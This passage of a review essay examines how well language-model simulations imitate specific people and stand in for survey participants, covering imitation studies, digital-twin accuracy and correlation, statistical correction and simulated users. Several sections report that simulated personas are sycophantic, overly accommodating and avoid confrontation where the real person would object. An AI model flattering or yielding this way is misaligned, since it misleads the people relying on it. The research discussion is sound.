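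Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the six answers to each question by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. Five strangers did the same after reading a short profile. The friends most often ranked the volunteer's own answers first. The strangers preferred one of the simulations to the real answers, by a margin too large to be chance. A prospective student judging a simulation of a professor they have never met is in the same position as the strangers.

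All five versions used the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Some were fine-tuned, some retrieved old messages and some did both. In the friends' rankings, fine-tuning alone beat standard retrieval alone 60.8% of the time. Combining the two beat retrieval alone 69.4% of the time and fine-tuning alone 61.4% of the time.

Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, and retrieval helped most with opinions. For example, when asked about films, the fine-tuned model gave a short answer in the volunteer's manner but named only genres. The model with retrieval mentioned *The Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like the volunteer. Fine-tuning probably captures habits such as brevity easily because they appear in thousands of messages. An opinion may appear only once or twice in ten years, which is enough for retrieval but has little effect on the model's weights.

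Similarity to the volunteer's wording increased as Guo and colleagues added older messages, until the archive covered about eight years. It then levelled off and fell slightly, perhaps because the oldest messages no longer reflected how the volunteer wrote.

The study simulated only one person, which is its main limitation. Its significance tests also seem to treat every ranking as independent, although the same seven friends produced all of them. The results are therefore less certain than the reported probabilities suggest.

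### Three minutes with an acquaintance

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) covered more people and used live conversation. The study simulated 12 people. Each of its 114 participants chatted for three minutes at a time with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person, then judged which it was. Some models were prompted with a sample of the person's chats, and others were fine-tuned on the person's message history. Except where the table says otherwise, the models could also look up summaries of old conversations.

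| Who was answering | Participants thought it was the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5% |
| o1, prompted | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the full set, no memory | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the full set | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

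In the last row, participants took the real person for an AI 29% of the time, so the right comparison for the best model's 44% is 71%, not 100%. With equal numbers of real and simulated chats, participants would have been right about 63% of the time, an advantage of 0.26 on Brunet's scale.

A small model fine-tuned on 500 examples did as well as Claude, a much more capable model given only a prompt. The prompted models' writing was too polished and enthusiastic. The fine-tuned models sounded more like the person but sometimes changed the subject abruptly. Shi and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from real messages, which often respond to events outside the conversation.

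Adding memory to the fully trained model raised its success rate by two percentage points, well within the margin of error. Participants' ratings rose for chats about the person's life and fell slightly for chats on general topics, where the model sometimes forced remembered facts into the conversation. These changes may also be due to chance, but they are consistent with Guo and colleagues' findings on style and content.

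Participants often exposed a model by asking about current events or conditions where the imitated person was. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't work. People who often texted the person were better at spotting the imitation, while even friends and siblings struggled if they rarely exchanged messages. To test a simulated professor's emails, a builder should therefore choose people who regularly receive emails from her, rather than people who know her mainly in person.

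### Recognising a reply and writing one

*TwinVoice*, a benchmark by Du and colleagues, separates six abilities involved in imitating someone. Models were best at matching the person's vocabulary and opinions, and worst at matching their tone and recalling facts about them.

The models also recognised a person's replies better than they wrote them. Averaged over the three kinds of material, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the real reply from four options 76.2% of the time. When it wrote its own reply, a model judge chose that reply over the three wrong options only 47.9% of the time. Testing whether a model can pick out a professor's real email therefore doesn't show whether it can write like that professor.

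The multiple-choice scores may also be too high for some of the material. Claude identified the right line for characters from novels 90.2% of the time, but the right reply for social media users only 53.9% of the time. Models had written the wrong options for the novels, so the original may have stood out as the only human one. The novels were also old enough to be freely available online, so Claude may have been trained on them. The wrong options for the social media users were other people's real replies, which makes that test fairer.

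Du and colleagues report that models perform below the human level, but their direct comparison covers only 50 of the social media items. GPT-5 was right on 30 of them (60%), and a majority vote of three human annotators was right on 33 (66%).

### Can a model imitate someone better than a friend can?

In the studies above, no person tried to imitate the target, so we can't tell from them how hard imitation is. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) adds this comparison with a test called the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two players. One is a person the interrogator knows, and the other imitates that person. All three discuss an imaginary problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid personal questions unrelated to the topic because they would make the game too easy.

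The researchers first measured a human baseline with ten groups of three friends. Interrogators identified the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, or 56.7%. When they were wrong, they still gave their choice an average probability of 72%.

The team then used Gemini 1.5 Pro, without fine-tuning, to simulate the study's lead author. For each reply, the prompt included his autobiography, personality scores, notes on his writing style, and relevant passages from an archive of 434,085 messages. Twenty of his friends took part without knowing that one of the players was an AI. In some rounds, the simulation played against a friend imitating him, and in others against the author himself.

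| Choice facing the interrogator | Result | 95% interval | Probability of a result this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real friend or human imitator | Chose the real friend in 17 of 30 | 39–73% | 58% |
| Simulation or human imitator | Chose the simulation in 7 of 10 | 40–89% | 34% |
| Author or simulation | Chose the author in 13 of 20 | 43–82% | 26% |

The figures in the last column show how little these samples can establish. If interrogators had tossed a coin in each of ten rounds, the probability of choosing the simulation at least seven times would be

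(120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 17%.

The numbers in brackets count the ways of getting seven, eight, nine and ten heads. An equally uneven result in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the total for both directions is 34%. By the usual 5% standard, the result would count as more than chance only if interrogators had chosen the simulation in at least nine of the ten rounds, or the author in at least 15 of the 20.

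The results therefore don't show that the simulation imitates the author better than his friends do, or that it is indistinguishable from him. The interval for the last comparison runs from 43% to 82%, so the friends might be guessing or might spot the simulation four times out of five. If their true success rate were 65%, a study would need roughly 90 independent rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting that they do better than guessing. Small samples can still rule out extreme results. For example, it is unlikely that the author's friends recognise him 95% of the time under these conditions.

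More rounds of the same kind would not fix every problem. When the author played against the simulation, he had to answer two chats at once, while a separate copy handled each chat. By then, his friends had also seen the simulation's messages in an earlier round, which may have changed their idea of how he writes in the game. Even the all-human rounds gave no clear evidence that people can recognise a friend in this setting, so any failure to catch the simulation is weaker evidence that it writes like him.

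The friends' observations are more useful than how often they were right. Several thought the simulation exaggerated the author's habits. It used too many emojis, opened three messages the same way, and used one of his favourite phrases at the start of a conversation, when he tends to use it at the end. It also did not respond to an insult that he would have answered. One friend said it seemed more interested in sounding like him than in taking part in the conversation.

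In *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, Häyry (2025) noticed a similar lack of resistance when interviewing a chatbot version of the philosopher Peter Singer. Häyry, who knows Singer, found the answers close to what he would expect from him, except that the chatbot avoided confrontation at some crucial points. Singer agreed. Both cases fit the way instruction-tuned models tend to be accommodating in other roles. When testing a simulated professor, it would help to include some letters in which she ought to object, and to ask her colleagues whether she would have let the matter pass.

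The choice of messages also affects the simulation's voice. Early versions of the author's simulation were polite and reserved when they used only his WhatsApp messages to family, and aggressively flirtatious when they used only his Tinder messages. A professor's emails to co-authors may also be a poor guide to how she turns down a stranger. If her archive is large enough, the builder should first look for messages to the same kind of recipient.

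### The model of Daniel Dennett

The closest test on an academic used GPT-3, an early model by current standards. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) simulated the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 of his books and 269 articles, then put the same ten philosophical questions to him and to the model. The model answered each question four times, and participants tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five.

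| Participants | Result |
|---|---|
| 25 experts on Dennett's work | Right 51% of the time, when guessing would give 20% |
| 302 readers of philosophy blogs | About as good as the experts |
| 98 ordinary research participants | Close to chance at telling the model's answers from a human philosopher's |

The experts picked Dennett's answer from the five options 51% of the time, well above the 20% expected by chance but below the 80% the researchers had expected. The model had an advantage, since only one of its four answers had to be convincing. On two of the ten questions, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

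One question was whether a robot could ever have beliefs. Eleven of the 25 experts chose a machine-written answer that some robots already have beliefs. Only five chose Dennett's answer, that today's smart machines have no beliefs and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, explains why the experts were misled. In the 1970s and 1980s, Dennett argued that something, even a chess computer, has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is an effective way to predict what it will do. He later became more sceptical about AI, but those views made up a much smaller part of his writing. The model gave the answer that best fitted his work as a whole, and the experts recognised it, but it was the opposite of what Dennett told the researchers.

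A builder could reduce this kind of error by giving recent writing more weight, though too small an archive may make the model unstable. Schwitzgebel describes a related trade-off, which his student Bhavya Sharma identified while building a replica of him. A replica that stays very close to the person's writing can do little more than quote it, but one that departs too far becomes generic. Quotation is rarely enough for academic letters, because each applicant's situation differs slightly from those in the archive.

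### Sounding like someone and deciding like them

When readers mistake a simulation for a person, the text fits their idea of that person, but the simulation may not share her judgement. The Dennett experts' knowledge of his philosophy led them to the wrong answer because he had changed his mind. In the Personal Imitation Game, the author's friends could recognise a familiar phrase, but they couldn't check his plan for the elephant against anything he had done before.

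A simulation can also share someone's judgement and still sound wrong. If a model turns down the same applicants as a professor, for the same reasons, but writes each of them three friendly paragraphs instead of her usual two lines, her colleagues would notice immediately. The model might still be good enough for predicting whom she would accept. If it copies her emails perfectly but accepts students she would refuse, the convincing style makes the mistake harder to catch.

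When a builder compares simulated replies with a professor's real ones, voice and decisions therefore need separate judges. Suppose the comparison uses 90 emails not used to create the simulation. The model answers each email once, because choosing the best of several attempts would make it look better than it is. People who often correspond with the professor try to pick the reply she wrote, while other readers, who don't know which reply is hers, record only what each reply decides. The 90 emails would give a reasonable chance of detecting a moderate difference in voice, but they all involve only one professor, and several judges reading the same email don't count as independent tests.

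Controls can show whether judges are able to recognize the person's writing. *Panza* (2024), which studied an assistant that learns to write like its user from the user's own emails, compared the assistant's output with the user's real emails and with emails from an ordinary Llama model. The researchers expected judges to find the real emails believable and the ordinary model's emails unbelievable. If judges can't tell even these two apart, their acceptance of the simulation is weak evidence that it sounds like the user.

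As another control, someone could take a few of the professor's real replies and reverse the decision in each, keeping as much of her wording as possible, so that "I'm not taking anyone this year, sorry" becomes "I can take you this year, sorry for the wait". The judges would see each altered reply on its own, with the applicant's email, and say whether she could have written it. If they accept most of these replies, they are recognising her style without noticing what she would decide.

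## Using simulated people in place of research participants

Ibrahim and colleagues emailed the academics who wrote 18,000 articles to find out whom academics help. None of the recipients had agreed to take part in an experiment. Simulated academics would answer within minutes, for a few cents each. They don't get tired, and a researcher can repeat a study with them many times or put them in situations that might harm real people.

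These simulated academics need to give answers that lead to the same conclusion as real academics' answers would. They don't have to sound like anyone, because the researcher only counts their answers. The strongest case for substitution comes from digital twins, which simulate specific people, so researchers can compare the twins' answers with those people's answers.

### Twins built from interviews

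The best-known study of this kind, by Park, Zou and colleagues, first appeared in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. A new version, released in November 2026 as *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and took a personality test. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

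The researchers gave the model different descriptions of each participant and had it answer as that person. They withheld the person's answer to each question being predicted and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The first column of the table shows how often the model chose the participant's own survey answer.

| Basis for the answers | Matches the person | Divided by the retest | Progress from the most common answer to the retest |
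|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% | – |
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The earlier version became known for a figure of 85%, which is easy to mistake for the share of answers that the twins got right. It is a ratio:

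normalised accuracy = (twin's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with their own earlier answers)

The division accounts for people not always giving the same answer twice. The second column shows the new averages adjusted this way. However, the division makes weak predictions look strong, because giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% without using any information about the individual.

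The last column therefore measures progress from that baseline as (A − B)/(R − B), where A is the twin's accuracy, B is the baseline and R is the person's own consistency on retest. By this measure, demographics add almost nothing, while an interview gets the twin halfway from the baseline to the person's own consistency.

A twin with 100% normalised accuracy would still not be perfect. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time. Two of her answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a twin that always says "yes" will match her 80% of the time. Its normalised accuracy would be 118% (80/68), even though it never gives her "no" answers.

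A fraction of the interview provides most of the benefit. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered it to 68.7%, so the twins' accuracy depended much more on what people said than on how they said it. The interviews directly contained the answers to about one survey question in ten, and the model could infer answers to about four in ten from them. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

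The interview and survey didn't help predict people's choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.29 with the interview and survey, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. A professor who takes on a student also commits money and time, so her decision may be harder to predict than her opinions about admissions.

Three of the researchers cofounded Simile, which develops simulations of people, though the study was designed and its data collected before the company was founded.

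### Twins built from questionnaires

*Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and other subjects. Anyone can use it to build and test digital twins of these people.

The first twins scored 71.7% on questions withheld from them, compared with 81.7% for the participants' own retest. That is 88% of the retest score, but random answers scored 59.2%, or 72% of the retest score. Random answers score this high because the measure gives partial credit for near misses, unlike the exact matching in the interview study. The twins' gain over random answers was 56% of the retest's gain.

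The twins also reproduced only about half of the known psychological effects that the researchers tested. In one experiment, seeing a high or low number in the question should influence people's estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Only about 10% of the human participants knew the correct answer, 54, but 98.8% of the twins gave it, so the number in the question had no effect on the twins.

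### A test with 164 new outcomes

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the participants in Twin-2K-500 to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them did. The studies covered topics such as privacy, politics, shopping and hiring by algorithm. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance and asked the digital twins the same questions as their human counterparts.

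The full twins used GPT-4.1 with all of a person's earlier answers in the prompt. For comparison, one version of the prompt included only 14 demographic facts about the person, and another included no information about them.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
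| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the first two rows is small enough to be due to chance. The improvement in correlation is clearer, though 0.197 is still weak. Even without personal data, the correlation isn't zero, because some participants received different versions of a question and the model responded to those differences.

The twins' average answers were also off by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that a sample of about ten real people would estimate the average roughly as well.

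Changing the model made little difference. The researchers tried models including GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, but the original GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off did best, with a correlation of 0.232.

Part of the problem is that people are hard to predict from these data by any method. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on the same profiles plus real answers to each new question. Even with 650 people's answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29. It needed about 180 people's answers to match the twins' correlation, but only about 75 to match their accuracy. The twins made their predictions without any answers to the new questions, so they are of some use when a researcher has no human data yet.

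### What accuracy and correlation measure

For a single answer, accuracy in this study is

1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer).

Suppose four people rate a policy from 1 to 7. They answer 4, 5, 6 and 5, and their twins answer 5, 4, 5 and 6. Every twin is one point off on a scale with a range of six, so accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

Correlation depends on how far each answer is from the average, which is 5 for both groups. The people's distances are −1, 0, 1 and 0, and the twins' are 0, −1, 0 and 1. The products of the paired distances add up to zero:

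(−1)(0) + (0)(−1) + (1)(0) + (0)(1) = 0

The correlation is therefore also zero. The twins are close to everyone's answer but give no indication of who likes the policy more.

If the twins had answered 5, 6, 7 and 6, each would still be one point off, but the correlation would be 1. If every twin had answered 5, accuracy would rise to 0.917, even though identical answers can't distinguish one person from another. A twin can therefore score higher on accuracy by staying near the middle.

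The same difference appears in one real outcome, how much people felt a lack of control. Adding the full profile raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

A researcher can also calculate correlation in two directions. In the invented example below, two professors and their twins rate three statements from 1 to 7.

| Statement | First professor | Her twin | Second professor | His twin |
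|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants should be honest about their grades | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| I enjoy supervising students | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| I would admit someone without reading their application | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Across the three statements, each twin's answers correlate at 0.96 with its professor's. But on every statement the twins put the two professors in the wrong order, so the correlation across people is −1, and each professor would be better represented by the other's twin. The 0.96 is high because both professors value honesty and would read an application, which a model can guess without knowing either of them.

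Zhang and Ma report both kinds of correlation. They call the one across questions a participant-profile correlation and the one across people an item-level correlation. According to Peng and colleagues, the earlier version of the interview study correlated answers across questions, which helps explain why its figures were so much higher than theirs. The personality correlations in the new version may be high for the same reason. With demographics alone, the personality correlation was 0.73, although the average error was no lower than if everyone had been assigned the sample average.

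The right correlation depends on what someone wants to know. Finding out which of ten policies a professor would like most requires a correlation across questions, while finding out which professors would support one policy requires a correlation across people.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for systematic differences between twins and people. They had planned the accuracy and correlation measures in advance, but this part of the study was exploratory.

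The most general fault, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins stay too close to the model's default answers. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a full twin's answer differed on average by 0.252 from the person's answer, but by only 0.175 from the answer the model gave with no personal data.

The full twins were even closer, at 0.132, to twins built from demographics alone. The researchers interpret this as stereotyping. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* gives the example of a twin answering as an average woman would, instead of as the individual woman it represents.

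These distances may exaggerate both faults. Two answers from the same model share that model's tendencies, while a person's answer also depends on mood and chance, so even a good twin could be closer to another simulation than to the person it simulates. The near-equal accuracy of full and demographic twins is better evidence that the extra answers given to full twins changed their responses too little.

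Representation bias means that the twins are less accurate for some groups than for others. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views. Twins could therefore be less accurate in a study of first-generation students.

The twins also had ideological biases. Compared with their human counterparts, they were more accepting of hiring by algorithm, more likely to believe that people can be trusted, and less bothered by targeted advertising. They also rated ideas as less creative when the ideas came from humans.

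The last distortion, hyper-rationality, makes twins too knowledgeable and logical. In one new experiment, they did not show the usual human tendency to stay with a preselected option, though they showed it strongly in a famous version of the experiment, probably because the published result was in the model's training text. A researcher who validates twins on classic experiments may therefore be testing the model's knowledge of published psychology results.

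### Replies and tests on newer models

The new version of the interview study serves as a reply, because Park and colleagues measured several of these distortions in their own twins. The last column of the table shows the value a simulation would have if it matched the participants exactly.

| Distortion | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
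| Spread of answers | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Size of experimental effects | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Hyper-rationality in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

Detailed information about people roughly halved most distortions but had no effect on hyper-rationality. It also made the twins more individual. When twins had the interview and survey rather than only demographics, their agreement with a generic simulation fell from 75% to 64%, and their agreement with the real person rose from 61% to 73%.

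The two studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. The General Social Survey asks mostly about lasting attitudes and circumstances, and some of the twins were given answers to neighbouring questions from the same survey. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, where old answers are less useful. The economic games, where the interviews didn't help, resemble those situations more than the General Social Survey does. The studies also used different models and measures, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the gap between their results.

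A newer model can be better in some respects and worse in others. Park and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the older GPT-4o and found that GPT-4o's demographic twins had a more realistic spread of answers, while Claude's detailed profiles did more to correct the averages and the distribution of answers.

Fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' profiles and answers raised survey accuracy further, to 75.2%. But this requires human answers to the same questions the researcher wants to ask, and it did not solve the problems with the economic games.

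Independent tests from late 2026 give less support for replacing participants with simulated people. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center found that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults. In a second part of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they add that the twins exaggerated differences between groups and nearly all gave the same answer to some questions.

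Election results can be used to check both simulated and real respondents. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, simulated polls had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the margin in 14 races, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls on the same day. This measure gives extra weight to large misses. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, and 14 races is a small sample.

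The same company also compared twins with its own polls. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that the twins came within 2.1 points of the polls on approval of President Trump, which pollsters ask about constantly, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent subjects. Twins may therefore be least reliable on the questions where a new survey would be most useful.

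Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, reached a more mixed conclusion using the LISS panel, a long-running group of survey respondents. They built personas from people's answers before 2023 and tested them on later answers. Including the earlier answers brought the overall distribution of responses closer to the human one, especially on stable values, but predictions about individuals remained limited.

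Repeating a simulation doesn't replace these comparisons. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, describes a survey about plant-based meat that Jahn, Klinke and colleagues ran in three weekly waves, alongside 21 simulated datasets. The simulated samples came to resemble one another more closely than they resembled the human samples.

The comparison should also include a simple statistical alternative. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) tested language models against a copula, a statistical model that learns from real respondents how each answer is distributed and how answers are linked. On a score for matching answer distributions, with a maximum of 1, a second human sample reached 0.99, the copula reached 0.98, and no language model exceeded 0.90. On the overall score, however, the best language models were indistinguishable from a sample of 100 real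 people, because samples that small vary so much. A claim that simulated respondents are as good as a small human sample may therefore mean little.

### Exploration or replacement

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that researchers can overcome the main obstacles to simulation. Stanford University (2025) quotes Anthis on how similar models are to people, but also reports the faults Anthis sees, including biased, sycophantic and too uniform answers and poor performance in new settings. Anthis and colleagues still consider simulations good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, and think wider use may soon be possible.

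After a pilot study with simulated people, real participants can correct its mistakes only about the ideas that the researcher goes on to test. If simulated professors all ignore a new form of application that would have persuaded real ones, the researcher may drop it and never find out. Testing a few of the rejected ideas on real people is therefore worthwhile.

A pilot can also mislead the researcher about how many people to recruit. Stanford HAI's *social science moves in silico* lists estimating sample sizes among the uses of simulation, but the inflated effects in the interview study make this risky. A standard two-group experiment needs roughly 16/d² people per group, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. If the true effect is 0.2, that is about 400 people per group. Twins that exaggerate the effect 4.9 times would suggest an effect of 0.98 and only 17 people per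 group, and a study that small would very likely miss the true effect.

Some pilots use simulated respondents to test a survey's wording and don't depend on their answers. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), for example, uses them to check whether people from different groups would understand a question in the same way. The researcher reads the model's reasoning, rewrites questions that seem ambiguous and then asks real people. If the model wrongly flags a question, the researcher loses only a little editing time. The method can still miss a confusing question if the model can interpret it more easily than people can.

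One kind of argument against substitution concerns accuracy and could weaken as models improve. *AI surrogates and illusions of generalizability in cognitive science* (Crockett and Messeri, 2025) partly makes this kind of argument. It argues that researchers who hope to study a wider range of people through simulation may instead entrench methods that narrow what their findings apply to. If digital twins work best for educated people with moderate views, as Peng and colleagues found, a larger simulated sample would hide this problem instead of solving it.

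The other argument would apply even to accurate simulations. The Pew Research Center accepts that AI may eventually imitate people's answers better, but says the point of polling is to ask real people for their views. *UnexpectedParrots* cites a similar concern about research interviews, where what participants say is the finding. A simulated doctoral student might describe a plausible conflict with a supervisor that no one had experienced.

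This second argument is strongest when research gives people a say in decisions that affect them. It matters less when a researcher wants to know which of two buttons website visitors will click.

### Correcting simulated answers with a human sample

Hullman, Broska and Sun (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish two ways of dealing with errors in simulated answers. A researcher can improve the prompts or the model until the simulated answers look right, which may be enough for exploration but doesn't guarantee that answers to the next question will be accurate. Alternatively, she can collect some human answers to the same question and use them to correct the simulated ones statistically. Under stated assumptions, the second method gives valid results and can be more precise than using the human sample alone.

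Suppose a researcher has twins of 1,000 professors and wants to know the average length of professors' replies to applicants. The twins' replies average 90 words. She then obtains real replies from 50 of these professors, chosen at random. These average 62 words, while the replies from the same 50 professors' twins average 88. The twins' replies are therefore 26 words too long on average in this sample, so she subtracts 26 from 90 and estimates that professors' replies average 64 words.

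A more general version lets her decide how much weight to give the twins:

estimate = H + λ(T − Tₕ)

H is the average of the human answers, T is the average for all the twins, and Tₕ is the average for the twins of the people who answered. With λ = 1, the estimate is 62 + (90 − 88), or 64 again, and with λ = 0 it is just the human average, 62.

Giving the twins' answers full weight can make an estimate worse than one from the human sample alone. It improves the estimate only if the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers, measured across people, is more than half the ratio of the twins' spread to the people's. If twins vary 0.7 times as much as people, the correlation must exceed 0.35, which is well above the average in the study by Peng and colleagues.

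A researcher can avoid this by choosing the weight that gives the most precise estimate. With many twins, n human participants are then worth about

n / (1 − r²)

participants, where r is the correlation across people. At r = 0.197, 100 participants are worth 104, so the twins hardly repay the effort of building them. At r = 0.7, 100 participants are worth 196. High accuracy doesn't help here unless the twins also distinguish between people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) examines the same trade-off, asking whether twins predict enough of the variation among people to justify their cost.

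The correction requires that the professors who answer represent the whole group, but those who volunteer for a study may write longer replies than those who don't. It also corrects only the average, so an individual twin may still be badly wrong. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) also distinguishes average from individual accuracy. It recommends using a model's estimates only after comparing them with human data and showing that the remaining error is smaller than a margin set in advance. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a small human sample would often miss one.

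### Simulated users for testing assistants

Software developers who test assistants on simulated users usually want to know which assistant works best. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compares simulated users with real ones, using 909 conversations in which real people used an assistant for mathematics tutoring or for writing a document. It examines whether the simulated users' messages were similar to the real users' messages, and whether they led to similar ratings of the assistants.

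The best simulated users had profiles describing a real user's background and writing style. Their ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings in both tasks. This is enough to identify a clearly weak assistant, but not to choose reliably between two of nearly equal quality.

Simulated users can make an assistant look better than it is, as in the customer-service study described earlier, but a test may still rank assistants correctly if it raises all their scores by the same amount. The ranking can be wrong if one assistant benefits more than the others from patient users who explain everything. For example, a tutor that never checks whether a student has understood may do well with simulated students, who rarely go quiet when they are confused. A developer should therefore have real people use at least the top few assistants before choosing one.

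### Choosing a use

Whether simulated people are good enough depends on which errors would change the researcher's conclusion.

| Use | Errors it can tolerate | Errors that would spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding confusing survey questions | Wrong averages and too little variety | Twins that understand what people would misread |
| Deciding which ideas to test first | Effects that are all too large | Effects in the wrong order |
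| Planning the size of a study | Very small errors in the size of the effect | Exaggerated effects |
| Estimating a group's average | Errors that a human sample can correct | A human sample that doesn't represent the group |
| Predicting who will agree | The same error for everyone | A weak correlation across people |
| Predicting one person's answer | Errors too small to affect the decision | Being no better than the group's most common answer |
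| Ranking assistants | Simulated users who are equally easy on every assistant | Simulated users who favour one assistant |
| Learning about people's experiences | None | Any invented experience |

The interview study's results are somewhat encouraging for the second use. Across its five experiments, simulated and real effect sizes had a correlation of 0.92, although the simulated effects were far too large. Five experiments are too few to show that simulations will usually rank effects in the right order.

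A researcher can decide whether to use simulated people in four steps:

1. Write down the conclusion the study should support and the number it depends on, such as an average, a difference between groups or a ranking. If the conclusion depends on what people have actually experienced or want a say in, use real participants.
2. Choose the simplest alternative that the simulation has to beat. This could be the most common answer, a demographic description or a small human sample.
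3. Collect human answers to some of the same questions, from people who represent the group, and set the largest acceptable error before looking at the simulated answers. Include new questions as well as well-known ones.
4. Use the simulated answers as they are only if the error is within that limit. If the aim is a group average, the human answers can correct a larger error. For other aims, use people.

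Suppose a university wants to know what share of its 800 professors would accept a rule requiring them to answer every applicant. It could ask a random sample of 100. If it also used language-model twins of all 800, and the twins' answers had a correlation of 0.2 with the professors' real answers, the twins would add about as much precision as asking four more professors.

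## Letting a simulated academic answer for a real one

A simulated professor's mistake distorts an average when a researcher is counting answers, but an applicant who relies on it may turn down another offer, and the real professor may have to deal with the consequences. Two cases from 2026 differ mainly in consent. Harvard Business School built digital twins of seven teachers who volunteered, while Grammarly, the writing software, sold advice under the names of scholars and writers who had never agreed to it.

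### Twins that teachers agreed to

The Harvard twins are part of an eight-week online course for people starting companies, which opened in April 2026 and costs $699. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Harvard’s $699 startup bootcamp has professors who never sleep*, reports that the seven professors and senior lecturers volunteered. They sat for interviews and recording sessions, and they still give feedback on their twins.

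*Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that founders can add the twins to a group text chat about a business idea, or practise a pitch to a video avatar that looks like the professor and asks follow-up questions. The avatars' advice draws on both the professor's expertise and research from the school, so a founder may not be able to tell whether advice from the twin of Shikhar Ghosh, one of the seven, is Ghosh's opinion or a colleague's theory.

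The course also offers live sessions with experts and a chance to pitch to investors for $100,000. It carries no academic credit, and the twins serve as mentors and practice partners. A bad answer from a twin could still harm someone's business, but it doesn't commit a professor to supervising anyone.

Times Higher Education's *‘I can speak to students 24 hours a day’* (2026) describes lecturers at other universities who have made chatbots of themselves. Those involved say the chatbots give students an "extra layer" of support without threatening jobs, though some experiments showed a need for guardrails. David Joyner, a professor at Georgia Tech, used an avatar with his own face and voice in an online course in 2025.

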